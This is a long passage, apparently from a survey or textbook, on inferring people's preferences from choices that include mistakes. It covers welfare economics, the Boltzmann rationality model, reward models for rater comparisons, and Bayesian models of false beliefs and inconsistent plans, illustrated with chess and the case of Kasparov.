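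An observer separates mistakes from preferences when deciding which choices to count as evidence of what a person wants. Bernheim and Rangel propose leaving out choices made when the person misperceived the options, perhaps by overlooking some or wrongly forecasting the consequences. A mistake is then one of these excluded choices that conflicts with what the person chooses when they perceive the options correctly. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. These visitors don't want to be run over, and the choices they make when they notice the traffic are a better guide to what they want.

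Kasparov's resignation fits the scheme well. Suppose he would have chosen 45...Qe3 after seeing the analysis. If we count both that choice and the resignation, we can't rank a draw against a loss. But there is good reason to think he misperceived his options when he resigned in New York, since he apparently thought every move lost. If we leave out the resignation, the draw ranks above the loss, and we don't have to assume anything about how badly he wanted to win.

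The first objection to Bernheim and Rangel's method is that someone has to decide which features belong to an option and which are ancillary conditions. They suggest imagining that a planner makes the decision on the person's behalf. A feature belongs to the option if it stays the same whoever chooses, as a car's colour does. The parent's opponent is also still the child whoever chooses the moves, so losing to one's child is a different outcome from losing to a stranger, and the parent's choices in the two games don't conflict. The same reasoning applies to the player who takes money to lose. Analysts may still classify some features differently, but Bernheim and Rangel reply that their method works with any classification and shows exactly where analysts disagree.

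*Welfare and the Act of Choosing* identifies cases that this planner test can't handle, in which people care about the act of choosing itself, out of guilt, pride or enjoyment of their autonomy. If the parent wants to make the losing move personally, a planner who makes it instead takes away part of what the parent wanted. In such cases, ordinary choice data may not be enough to infer the person's welfare.

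A second objection is that the ranking may leave too much undecided. If the smoker buys cigarettes in the evening and throws them away in the morning, the ranking places neither smoking nor not smoking above the other. Bernheim and Rangel accept this and think it better to admit the ambiguity than to hide it. They also prove that their ranking approaches the standard one as a person's inconsistencies become small, but this helps little with a smoker whose choices are very inconsistent.

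One proposal uses evidence from neuroscience to decide whether choices made in addiction are mistakes or preferences. The argument is that repeated use of an addictive substance damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when certain cues are present, such as the sight of the drug. If so, an observer inferring the person's preferences should leave out choices made near those cues and rely on others, such as commitments made in advance.

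Analysts have to decide which choices are suspect, and that decision can determine which preferences they infer. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that analysts provisionally label a choice as suspect, check whether their conclusion changes when they include it again, and settle disputes with evidence about how the person processed information. This approach is convincing when a visitor looks the wrong way or a player misreads a position. It is less convincing for the smoker, because a critic could accept the neuroscience and still regard the craving as a new want rather than a faulty forecast.

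Their definition also doesn't cover errors that nobody ever corrects. If no one had found the draw, Kasparov would never have had the chance to make a better-informed choice that contradicted his resignation. A powerful chess engine might find many errors of this kind.

### Kőszegi and Rabin: what choices can't show

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, argue that choices alone can't show which situations make people better off, even if everyone is perfectly rational. If h(x | X) is a person's happiness with option x when choosing from the set X, a rational person picks the option in X with the highest h. Adding 100 to h for every option in one set, Z, doesn't change which option in Z is best, so the person's behaviour stays the same. But if 100 is large enough, facing Z now makes the person happier than facing any other set. Any pattern of choices is therefore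 compatible with any given situation being the best one for the person.

One deliberately absurd example is someone who always chooses cake over a painful early death but would be happiest if death were unavoidable. Asking this person to choose between having that choice and facing certain death doesn't help, because choosing the situation with cake is just another way of avoiding death. A more believable example is a player who takes every bribe offered but would be happier if nobody offered one.

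Mistakes are hard to observe because an observer may be able to measure how someone fares with the option they chose, but not how they would have fared with the one they turned down. Kőszegi and Rabin still think revealed preference, combined with sensible extra assumptions, is the best scientific approach to well-being so far. They want economists to state those assumptions openly and use them to infer both preferences and mistakes.

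Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis*, illustrate the method with coin flips. They assume that a woman's preferences for money don't depend on how a coin lands. After three heads in a row, she turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. If the coin is fair, her choice costs her $2.50 on average. If she is neutral about risk, it makes sense only if she puts the chance of tails above about 54 per cent. After three tails she makes the opposite error, and with no previous flips she takes the bets that pay more on average. This pattern suggests the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of one result makes the other more likely.

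The observer can now use her error to learn which fruit she prefers. After three heads, she chooses a bet that pays four apples on heads and four oranges on tails over one that pays five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Because she expects tails, her choice suggests that she would rather have four oranges than five apples. The choice would be puzzling if she thought heads and tails were equally likely, since the bet she rejected pays more of both fruits on average.

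An observer could use the same method to distinguish the two players who make the risky sacrifice, by offering each small bets on the result. A player who bets as if the sacrifice works 97 per cent of the time has misjudged it, while one who bets as if it works 70 per cent of the time and still plays it probably likes the move's beauty. Kőszegi and Rabin suggest a similar check for investors who trade too much, using their beliefs about the market to tell whether they enjoy trading or think they can beat the market.

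The smoker is a harder case because she may be wrong about herself. Kőszegi and Rabin describe an experiment in which heroin addicts put a price on a future dose of a substitute drug. Those who were currently deprived valued it more than those who were not, although their present state did not affect how they would feel later. If experienced addicts misjudge their future cravings, a teenager who takes up smoking may well do the same. Starting to smoke would then be a mistake, but smoking a cigarette today might or might not be.

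Someone determined to defend human rationality can always reinterpret an apparent mistake as an unusual preference. Perhaps the woman with the coin enjoys betting on tails after three heads. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that no behaviour could refute this, but they reply that the gambler's fallacy predicts her choices in advance, whereas explaining them as preferences means inventing a taste to fit each one afterwards. This is a good reason to prefer their explanation, but it relies on a judgement about what makes an explanation good, and Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility proof limits how much a preference for simple explanations can help.

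Kőszegi and Rabin also point out that a policymaker may not need to identify mistakes if researchers can measure happiness and compare people in different situations directly. One study they cite found that people likely to smoke were happier where tobacco taxes were higher. This result supports the smoker's claim that she wants to stop, although it could also arise if she smokes rationally but dislikes the temptation. A government can use such averages to set a tax, but an assistant can't use them to choose Kasparov's next move because it has to evaluate positions he has never reached.

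In response to these difficulties, Bernheim argues in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* for defining welfare directly by choice, because any account of the objectives behind people's choices may rest on assumptions that nobody can verify. But his approach with Rangel needs similar assumptions when it excludes suspect choices. Bernheim and Rangel use them to decide which choices count as evidence, whereas Kőszegi and Rabin use them to interpret the choices people make.

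More recent work often models people's welfare and the causes of their unwise decisions together. The causes listed in *Behavioral Incentive Compatibility and Empirically Informed Welfare Analysis* (Rees-Jones, 2024) include psychological factors, false beliefs, and preferences that the researcher considers irrelevant to welfare. Evidence can show that a smoker has a false belief about her future cravings. But if she knows all the facts and still wants the cigarette, the researcher has to decide whether that preference should count toward her welfare.

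## Treating errors as random noise

An observer can infer a person's preferences without identifying which actions were mistakes. It can assume that people mostly do what suits their goals, sometimes err at random, and make serious mistakes less often than minor ones. The Boltzmann rule expresses this assumption as a formula in which an action's probability grows exponentially with β times its value. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, write that early IRL assumed perfect demonstrators, and that several groups then arrived at the Boltzmann rule at about the same time for different reasons.

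### Where the rule comes from

The oldest source is Luce's choice axiom, from mathematical psychology. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, set out what follows from it. Each option has a positive desirability *v*, and a person chooses it with a probability equal to its share of the total:

P(option) = v(option) / sum of v over all options.

The ratio between two options' probabilities therefore never depends on what else is available. If a player picks A five times as often as B, he will still do so when C is unavailable. Luce's formula doesn't specify how desirability relates to reward. To get the Boltzmann rule, we must also assume that desirability is exp(β × reward).

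Economists reached the same formula from the opposite direction, by assuming that people make no mistakes at all. In a random-utility model, a person always takes the option with the highest total reward, but the observer can see only part of that reward. Rawat and Rust write the total as Q(a) + ε(a), where Q(a) is the part the observer can model and ε(a) stands for reasons known only to the person. If the hidden reasons are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve) with spread σ, then

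P(a) = exp(Q(a)/σ) / sum of exp(Q/σ) over all actions,

which is the Boltzmann rule with β = 1/σ. Take β = 2, so that σ = 0.5, and a player who has only A and B to choose from. He plays B whenever his hidden reasons favour it by more than 0.80, which happens about 17 per cent of the time. On this reading B isn't a blunder. Perhaps he had a train to catch and wanted a short game. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and explain its appeal by convenience, since a normal distribution would give no neat formula. They have the same reservation about the usual assumption that the hidden reasons on one occasion are unrelated to those on the next.

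Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, need no hidden reasons. Suppose the observer knows only that a person's choices fall short of the best by some average amount. Many patterns of choice fit that fact, and the observer picks the one with the most *entropy*, meaning the one that spreads probability as evenly as the fact allows. Maximising entropy for a given average value leads to

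log P(a) = β × value of a + constant,

which is the Boltzmann rule again. A larger average shortfall gives a smaller β. In the three-move example, β = 2 corresponds to a player who wants to win and gives up 0.23 of a win per move on average. The derivation assumes that the observer knows how large the errors are and nothing about their pattern. A player who falls for the same trick every time has a pattern, so the derivation excludes him from the start.

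Maximum-entropy IRL, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008, applies this idea to whole sequences of actions. In a common later version, the agent earns a bonus for being unpredictable. Rawat and Rust object that it is unclear why anyone would care how random their own policy is. They mention a better motive from Matějka and McKay, in which entropy measures the effort of learning about the options before choosing, but that result covers only a single choice, not a long series.

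Bayesian IRL, from 2007, assumes the rule instead of deriving it. According to Jeon and colleagues, the method uses the rule as the likelihood in Bayes' theorem and updates a full set of beliefs about the reward function, much as the observers of move B did.

A good fit between the Boltzmann rule and someone's behaviour doesn't show whether that person makes mistakes, has private reasons, or finds that examining the options takes too much effort. The difference matters for an assistant, because it should correct a blunder but not a choice made for private reasons.

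### What β does

The table gives the probability of each move for a player who wants to win, using the true chances of 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05. The last column shows how many times more likely B is if the player wants to lose.

| β | A | B | C | Evidence from B for "wants to lose" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 |
| 2 | 72% | 15% | 13% | 3.0 |
| 5 | 97% | 1.8% | 1.4% | 24 |
| 20 | almost 100% | 1 in 8.9 million | 1 in 24 million | 2.39 million |
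| infinite | 100% | 0 | 0 | undefined |

At β = 0 the player's moves carry no information about his goal, and at moderate values the observer learns a little from each one. As β grows, every move becomes stronger evidence, including those the observer misreads, so Ghosal and colleagues advise anyone unsure of β to guess low. They prove that when a person makes a suboptimal choice, the likelihood of the person's true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

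The observer can't measure β from choices alone, because β appears only multiplied by the reward. Suppose one player values a win at 1 and has β = 2, while another values it at 10 and has β = 0.2. The product is 2 for both, so in every position they choose each move with the same probability. No one could tell from their games that the second player cares ten times as much about winning and is ten times as careless. The three-move example avoided this problem by fixing the value of a win at 1. Adding a constant to the value of every move also leaves the choices unchanged, so the observer can infer only the differences between the moves' values, not the values themselves.

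### Two options at a time

Companies that train language models on human ratings commonly show a rater two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then fit a reward model, a program that scores answers, so that its scores predict the raters' choices. The standard formula is the Bradley-Terry model, named after a 1952 paper on paired comparisons:

P(first answer preferred) = exp(βr₁) / (exp(βr₁) + exp(βr₂)),

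where r₁ and r₂ are the two scores. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options. Jeon and colleagues show that many other kinds of feedback fit the same form once we say what the person was choosing between. Someone who switches a robot off, for example, has chosen "stop here" over whatever the robot was about to do.

According to Ghosal and colleagues, much earlier work leaves β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. If 90 per cent of raters prefer the first answer, the fitted gap in scores is ln 9, or about 2.2, and if 60 per cent prefer it, the gap is about 0.4. A large gap can mean that one answer is much better or that the difference was easy to see. This ambiguity does little harm as long as all the ratings are equally reliable, because all the scores are scaled by the same factor.

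Errors that most raters share are more serious. Under the Boltzmann rule, with any β above zero, people choose the better of two options more often than the worse one. So if most raters prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, the model can fit their choices only by scoring the wrong answer higher, and collecting more ratings of the same pair reinforces that ranking.

### One blunder and five

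The same thing happens in the chess example. Suppose β = 2 and the observer uses the true chances and starts with odds of 99 to 1 that the player wants to win. The player chooses B with probability 0.146 if he wants to win and 0.433 if he wants to lose, so each B multiplies the odds for "wants to lose" by 2.97. He chooses A with probability 0.722 if he wants to win and 0.088 if he wants to lose, so each A multiplies the odds for "wants to win" by 8.25.

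One good move therefore offsets nearly two blunders. If he plays A seven times in ten and B the other three, the observer ends up with odds of nearly 10 million to 1 that he wants to win. The rule works very well with errors like these, which is a good part of its appeal.

Now suppose the same kind of position comes up again and again, and he takes the knight every time. The odds that he wants to win change as follows:

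| Times he has played B | Odds that he wants to win |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99 to 1 |
| 1 | 33 to 1 |
| 2 | 11 to 1 |
| 3 | 3.8 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 1 to 2.3 |

The fifth blunder overturns the prior, and after ten the observer puts the odds that Kasparov wants to lose at more than 500 to 1. Lowering β only delays this. At β = 0.5 it takes nineteen blunders, and the observer must assume that a player who wants to win chooses the best of three moves only 43 per cent of the time.

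The calculation is wrong because it treats each B as an independent error, when all five come from the same misunderstanding. If the observer counted the five blunders as one piece of evidence, the odds would end at 33 to 1 in favour of winning.

A player who wants to win has a probability of about 1 in 15,000 of choosing B five times in a row. For a player who wants to lose, the probability is only about 1 in 65, since he should have given away his queen about half the time. The inference favours the second account because it predicts the moves better, but the low probabilities should warn an observer who checks them that neither account predicts the record well. The shallow-search model from the earlier example gives the same five moves a probability of about 97 per cent.

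### How people err in solved endgames

Whether this matters in practice depends on whether real errors recur. Chess endgames are a good place to check, because computers have solved every position with six or fewer pieces. In *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016) took about 200 million amateur games from an internet chess server and about a million tournament games by top players. They kept positions with at most six pieces where the player to move was not already lost, leaving 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players. They counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. The amateur analysis used only games that gave each player three minutes for the whole game, which made up a large share of the amateur games.

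Players blundered much more often when a larger fraction of their legal moves were blunders. Anderson and colleagues call this fraction the *blunder potential*. Raising it by 0.2 increased amateurs' error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating did, a gap at which the stronger player should score about 97 per cent against the weaker one. Elite players rated 2700 blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

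This much is compatible with random noise. If a position has *n* legal moves, *b* of them are blunders, and all blunders cost the same, then the Boltzmann rule predicts a blunder rate of

b / (c(n − b) + b),

where *c* is how many times likelier the player is to choose any given sound move than any given blunder. Anderson and colleagues fitted this very curve and found that it captured the overall trend well, with *c* at about 15 for the amateurs and about 100 for the elite. They describe it as a kind of quantal response. Averaged over millions of different positions, then, human error looks fairly Boltzmann-like.

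Some endgame positions occurred thousands of times in the amateur data, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players of different strength in the same position. The Boltzmann model gives stronger players a higher β, which means they should blunder less in every position. But in several of the most frequent positions, strength made almost no difference, and in several others the stronger players blundered *more*. The positions where stronger players did worse were all forced wins in which the worst possible result was a draw, so a blunder had the same consequence for everyone, and the players had nothing to gain by delaying. No choice of β for each player reproduces this reversal. Stronger players probably share some habit or rule of thumb that misleads them in these positions, though the data don't show what it is.

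The curve that assumes all blunders are equally bad predicts the same error rate for all positions with the same numbers of sound moves and blunders. In another of their tests, which compared such positions, a program predicted whether a player would blunder with 70 per cent accuracy on average, where guessing would give 50. The program was given only the numbers of sound moves and blunders available to the opponent on the next turn. Some of this accuracy could come from differences in how bad the blunders were, since turning a win into a loss is worse than turning it into a draw, but the result is still hard to reconcile with noise that depends only on the stakes.

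These are mostly fast games in simple positions, and the reversals came from a few endgames. Skill also helped overall, even with the position held fixed. But the study shows that strong players reliably make mistakes in some positions, and the five-blunder calculation goes wrong in those cases.

### Attempts to repair the rule

Bobu and colleagues start from a different fault, which the rule inherits from Luce. If there are two equally good paths around an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, the rule gives each a probability of one half. Adding two more paths on the right, nearly identical to the existing one, lowers the probability of going left to a quarter. In the chess example, if the player could take the knight in three equally bad ways instead of one, his chance of finding A would fall from 72 to 56 per cent at β = 2.

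Their alternative, LESS, divides each option's weight by a measure of how many options are similar to it, so that near-duplicates share a single option's probability. They tested it online with 80 people, excluding three who failed an attention check. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5 per cent went left. A separate group of 37 saw three good paths on the right, and 41 per cent of them went left. The Boltzmann rule had predicted 23 per cent for this group, and LESS had predicted 47.5. The result is clear evidence against the Boltzmann prediction but weaker evidence for LESS, because a sample of 37 could easily miss a real difference of six points. In a later test with a robot arm, LESS gave more consistent inferences from a single demonstration in two tasks out of three, but less consistent ones when the robot pooled all twelve participants' demonstrations.

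LESS does not help with the player who keeps taking the knight. His three possible moves are quite different from one another, so grouping similar options does not change the calculation.

A more direct repair is to estimate β instead of assuming it. Since choices alone can't separate β from the scale of the reward, Ghosal and colleagues first give people a known goal, such as reaching certain coloured squares on a grid, and measure how reliably they pursue it. They estimate β separately for each kind of feedback, because steering a robot well may be much harder than saying which of two routes is better. In a study with seven people, the researchers deliberately made the steering slippery. The fitted β led to better inferences from the steering than the default of 1 and did no worse on the comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. It helped most when the program could choose which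 kind of feedback to ask for. The sample was very small, but simulations gave consistent results. They also showed that comparisons are more informative than demonstrations when people are very error-prone.

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic errors. Fitting β helped with short-sighted agents and with agents that cared too much about the most intense moment of an experience. It didn't help with over-optimistic agents, who overrate the chance of good outcomes. At some levels of optimism, the Boltzmann rule couldn't closely match their behaviour with any reward function. Even where fitting helped, an observer that knew the true bias often did much better. Move B resembles the over-optimistic case, where fitting didn't help, because the player overrates the move's prospects.

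β could also vary with the situation, as Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes. An observer might learn that this player is unreliable in positions with quiet sacrifices and set β near zero there. Five Bs would then barely move the odds. That is a real improvement, but the best it can do is ignore the moves. It can't recover what the shallow-search model gets from them, which is good evidence that he wants to win.

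Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, drop the assumption that a person's errors are independent of each other. Their model starts with a probability distribution over whole policies and updates it as it observes the person's actions. After the player takes the knight once or twice, the model predicts that he will do so again. They report that this method predicts people's behaviour as well as methods that imitate large amounts of human data, while needing far less of it. Their aim is to predict and cooperate with people whose reward is already known, so the result doesn't show that the method would infer an unknown goal correctly.

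### Watching someone who is still learning

Errors also change as people learn. A beginner may keep taking the knight for a month and then stop. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer can infer from such a person. In their set-up, the learner sees the reward each time it acts, while the observer sees only the actions and has to estimate the reward function as they happen.

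The first assumption is only that the learner has *no regret* in the long run, meaning that its average shortfall from the best policy shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find out which action the learner likes best. In the simplest case, it assumes that the learner's last action is the best one, and over time it is wrong hardly more often than the learner is. But it can't learn anything else about the reward function. For example, a learner who always plays A, out of three possible actions, has no regret if A is worth 1 and the others are worth nothing, or if all three are worth the same. Its behaviour is identical in both cases, so the observer's estimate must be far off in at least one of them, however long it watches.

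The Boltzmann assumption makes much more possible. Suppose the learner follows the rule using its current estimates of the rewards, and these estimates approach the truth quickly enough. The observer counts how often each action occurs and turns the rule around:

value of a = (1/β) × log(share of a) + constant.

If a player with β = 2 eventually chooses A 72.2 per cent of the time and B 14.6 per cent, then A is worth ½ × ln(0.722/0.146) = 0.80 more to him than B, which matches the true difference, 0.90 − 0.10. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a bound on the observer's total error across all actions. When the learner improves at a typical rate and no action becomes vanishingly rare, the average error shrinks towards zero. The observer has to know β and fix the additive constant in the values by convention.

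Because a Boltzmann learner keeps trying worse moves, and tries the very bad ones less often than the fairly bad ones, an observer can learn from its mistakes how it ranks the moves below the best. With β = 20, the player would choose C about once in 24 million moves, so the observer would need a very long time to learn how much he values it. The bound is therefore weaker when some actions are very rare. For other ways of measuring the observer's error, Abdel Sadek and colleagues offer conjectures but no proofs.

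They also concede that the Boltzmann rule doesn't capture bounded rationality, since a person who followed it perfectly would need perfect estimates of each action's value. Their guarantee depends on the learner's estimates becoming accurate. A player who never works out why taking the knight loses will keep believing that B wins 85 per cent of the time and A only 60. With β = 2, he plays B about 1.6 times as often as A. An observer using the formula infers that B is worth 0.25 more to him, mistaking an accurate measurement of what he believes about the two moves for a measurement of what he wants.

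## Models of false belief, inconsistent plans and faulty memory

An observer can avoid mistaking a repeated blunder for a wish to lose by treating the player's mistaken belief as a second unknown and inferring it together with his goal. Bayes' rule then becomes

P(R, θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | R, θ) × P(R) × P(θ),

where θ (theta) describes how the person errs. It could stand for a false belief, a degree of impatience or a rate of forgetting. P(θ) is the observer's prior on the error. Multiplying the two priors assumes that wants and errors are unrelated, which is convenient but not always true, since people often believe what they would like to be true.

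*Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) describes a simple way to do this kind of calculation. The program lists every combination of goal and starting situation and gives each a weight equal to its prior probability. After each action, it multiplies every weight by the probability of that action under that combination. It then finds the probability of a goal by adding up the weights of all the combinations that include it.

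Take the earlier player who captures the knight five times in a row, again with β = 2 and starting odds of 99 to 1 that he wants to win. The observer now allows for a false belief, that B wins 85 per cent of the time and A only 60. Its conclusion depends on the prior probability it gave the false belief:

| Prior probability of the false belief | Odds that he wants to win after five captures |
|---|---|
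| 0 | 1 to 2.3 |
| 1% | 3.8 to 1 |
| 50% | about 330 to 1 |

A player who wants to win and holds this belief makes all five captures with a probability of about 1 in 20, compared with 1 in 15,000 for one who knows the true chances. With the 1 per cent prior, the odds that the player wants to win stop falling after the fifth capture and recover to 11 to 1 by the tenth, because the observer gradually becomes convinced from the pattern that he holds the belief. Queen giveaways also help to distinguish a false belief from a wish to lose. A player who wants to lose and knows the true chances gives away his queen 48 per cent of the time, while one who wants to win but overrates B does so only 11 per cent of the time.

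### Resigning a game that seems lost

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) describes an observer that allows for false beliefs and for plans that people later abandon. In the model, a person assigns a probability to each way the world might be, updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, and chooses by the Boltzmann rule, which makes an option more likely to be chosen the better it seems given those beliefs.

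In the model, one false belief, that the position was lost, is enough to explain Kasparov's resignation in game 2. Suppose he values a win at 1, a draw at ½, a loss at 0, and avoiding further hours of defence at an extra 0.02. If he thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of drawing, playing on is worth 0.005 to him and resigning is worth 0.02, so he should resign. With a 90 per cent chance, playing on would be worth 0.45 and resigning would be a serious mistake.

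With β = 20, a player who wants the best result resigns 57 per cent of the time if he thinks the game is lost, but only about once in 5,400 times if he thinks he can probably draw. A player who wants to lose, and values a loss at 1 and a win at 0, resigns 62 per cent of the time in the first case and almost always in the second. From starting odds of 99 to 1 that Kasparov wants the best result, the observer reaches these conclusions:

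| Prior probability that he thinks the game is lost | Odds that he wants the best result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 55 |
| 1% | 1 to 1.7 |
| 50% | 35 to 1 |
| 90% | 78 to 1 |

A high prior that Kasparov missed the draw is reasonable, because Deep Blue missed it too. His resignation is still slight evidence against his wanting the best result, since a player who wants to lose is somewhat more likely to resign whatever he believes about the position. An observer could separate the belief from the goal by looking at positions that Kasparov knew were drawn, since a player who wanted to lose would resign those too.

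### Plans that change on the way

People also make plans that they later abandon. *Hyperbolic discounting* explains this by the way they weigh rewards that arrive later. A reward that arrives after a delay *d* counts for only

1 / (1 + k*d*)

of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and delays are in days. Someone choosing between $100 now and $110 tomorrow compares 100 with 110/2 = 55 and takes the $100. If both payments are 30 days further off, the comparison is between 100/31 = 3.23 and 110/32 = 3.44, so the person prefers to wait for the $110. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind. Under exponential discounting, which shrinks a reward by the same percentage for each day of delay, this reversal never happens.

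Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, illustrate the problem with a gym. Buying a membership costs 1, exercising costs 16, and the benefit, worth 30, comes one step after the exercise. With k = 1, the plan looks worthwhile from home:

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1.

At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so the person would rather go home. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, so it buys the membership and never exercises, while a *sophisticated* agent foresees it and doesn't buy the membership.

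Evans and his colleagues use the same distinction in a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice takes the shortest route to the café, which passes a donut store, and goes in for a donut. Beth takes a longer route that avoids the store and reaches the café. Alice's walk makes sense if she is naive, preferring the café from a distance but giving in when the donuts are near. If she had wanted a donut from the start, she would probably have gone to the other branch, which was closer. Beth could have the same tastes but know her own weakness.

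The observer considers combinations of tastes, beliefs, impatience, noise and type of agent (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). It gives each quantity a uniform prior over a limited range. For Alice, it concludes that she either chooses very noisily or is naive. If she is naive, she must value the café more than the donuts, or she wouldn't have set out for it, but not by enough to resist the donuts. If the noodle shop on Beth's route is closed, another possible explanation for her route is that she was heading there without knowing it was closed. Observing a single walk isn't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

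Observing more walks helps when the layout changes. In one test, the same person ate at the donut store twice and at the café once, having taken Beth's detour to get there. The observer model assigned a probability of 0.59 to this person preferring the café. A version of the model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and treated the café visit as noise. The 0.59 depends partly on the priors, and it rises if very noisy choices have a lower prior probability.

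The researchers checked these inferences against human judgement. They told 120 people that the walkers knew the area and showed them earlier visits to the café. These participants rated temptation as the best explanation of Alice's route and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of Beth's. In another experiment, 71 people without this background wrote their own explanations. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation, and the program ranked the explanations similarly. Temptation fits these walks only if the person's tastes fall within a narrow range, so it is less probable to begin with.

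The evidence from the three walks is weaker. Of 50 people who saw them, 54 per cent inferred a preference for the café, with a margin of error of 7 points, so the result is compatible with an even split. All these experiments compare the program's inferences with those of other observers, not with what anyone actually wanted. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that they need a better standard and more realistic settings.

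Even an observer that knows exactly how someone discounts may be unable to infer what they want. In the gym example, suppose a second person enjoys buying the membership (worth 1), finds exercise slightly unpleasant (worth −1) and gets no later benefit from it. If both people are naive and have k = 1, each values joining 1 more than staying home and, once at the gym, values leaving 1 more than exercising. Under the Boltzmann rule, they therefore behave identically. Without discounting, however, the first person gains 13 by joining and exercising, while the second does best by joining and going home. An assistant that has watched either of them can't tell whether to encourage exercise.

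Skalse and Abate prove that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every setting they consider, even with unlimited data. Observing another choice could still resolve this case. If both people were offered a slightly cheaper membership that obliged them to exercise, the first would accept, because they expect to exercise anyway, and the second would refuse. A fixed k is also a simplification. Wiegand (2026) measured the same people repeatedly in *Remote Experiments in Trust and Time* and found that their discounting varied systematically.

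### A wrong picture of how the world responds

Someone can also know where things are and what they want but misjudge what their actions will do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model such a person as acting well in an imagined world with slightly different rules. If T stands for the rules as the person imagines them, the value of taking action *a* in situation *s* is

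Q(s, a) = average over s′ drawn from T of [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here s′ is the situation that the person expects to follow, V(s′) is its value and γ sets how much the future counts. The person then uses these values to choose by the Boltzmann rule. Ordinary IRL puts the real rules into this equation and solves for R, so it attributes any errors caused by misunderstanding the rules to the person's goals.

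Reddy and his colleagues start with tasks whose goal the observer already knows and look for the rules T that make the person's actions most likely. The observer then uses these rules to infer the person's goal in new tasks. For a chess player, the tasks with a known goal could be exercises in which he must find a win. If he keeps missing quiet sacrifices there, the observer learns about his misjudgement without guessing his goal, much as Kőszegi and Rabin learned about the gambler's fallacy from bets on a coin.

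The researchers tested the method on 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The participants crashed often, as if they underestimated gravity. The rules that best explained their play had the game running more slowly than it really did. The researchers then built an assistant that calculated where the player would expect each button press to send the craft under those slower rules. It chose the real control that would send the craft closest to that point.

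Each participant played 45 rounds with the assistant and 45 without it, in varying order. They landed significantly more often with it and crashed significantly less (p < 0.0001 for both). On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions was 5.25 with the assistant and 2.75 without it. They also switched controls more often with the assistant, averaging 84 actions a minute instead of 18.

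This is good evidence that the assistant helped, but weaker evidence that it had identified the players' beliefs. The assistant also cut the craft's average speed by 30 per cent, and the study did not compare it with an assistant that only slowed the game down. Reddy and colleagues point out that people might know the real rules but plan with simpler ones because the real ones are too demanding. Such players could press the same buttons as players who are mistaken about the rules.

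The method also needs several known tasks. If a player only tries to reach one landing site, the observer can explain any action by supposing that the player thinks every button leads there. Attempts to reach different sites rule this out, because the same imagined rules have to explain them all. In a simulated grid where users had confused their direction buttons, ordinary IRL failed to learn their goals, but it succeeded when given the rules learned from known tasks. A rival method that tried to learn the rules and the goals at the same time did better than chance but much worse than this one. The method has handled only simple misunderstandings, with at most seven adjustable quantities in the continuous tasks.

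### Confused goals, short plans and slips

The earlier experiments in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* used a model that separates errors in goals, plans and actions. At each step, the agent may temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one, such as a misspelling of the word it wants to write. It plans only part of the way ahead and extends the plan when it runs out. It also occasionally takes an action it didn't intend.

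The length of a detour helps to separate these errors. Someone who turns back for their keys one step out of the house may have made a slip, but someone who walks to the bus stop first probably forgot to plan for the keys. In one of the two tasks, the fitted chance of a slip was 5 per cent per step. At that rate, five slips in a row would happen less than once in 3 million tries, so a poor plan is a much better explanation for a detour of that length.

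That task was a maze in which an agent collects one of three coloured gems and uses up a key at each locked door. In one example, the agent opens a door on the way to the red gem without collecting the other keys it needs, and locks itself out. People watching inferred that the red gem was its goal as soon as it opened the door, and so did the model. A Boltzmann observer that assumed full planning shifted its estimate towards the yellow gem, the only one the agent could still reach without a key. It mistook the result of a bad plan for the agent's goal, as did the engine that inferred Kasparov wanted to lose.

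Across 16 maze sequences, the model's estimates correlated at 0.87 with the average judgements of 18 people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the other task, 27 people watched an agent stack lettered blocks to spell a word, and the correlation was 0.86. When the agent spelled "paer", people and the model inferred that it meant "pear". The Boltzmann observer rated "reap" as more likely, because the agent could reach it from there in fewer moves.

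Simpler models did slightly better than the full model on slips in the maze, and the Boltzmann observer did well on planning errors in the block task, perhaps because the agent corrected them within a move or two and they looked like noise. The observer also had a short list of possible goals in advance. If the intended word wasn't on the list, the observer couldn't infer it, however much it allowed for spelling mistakes.

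### Faulty memory

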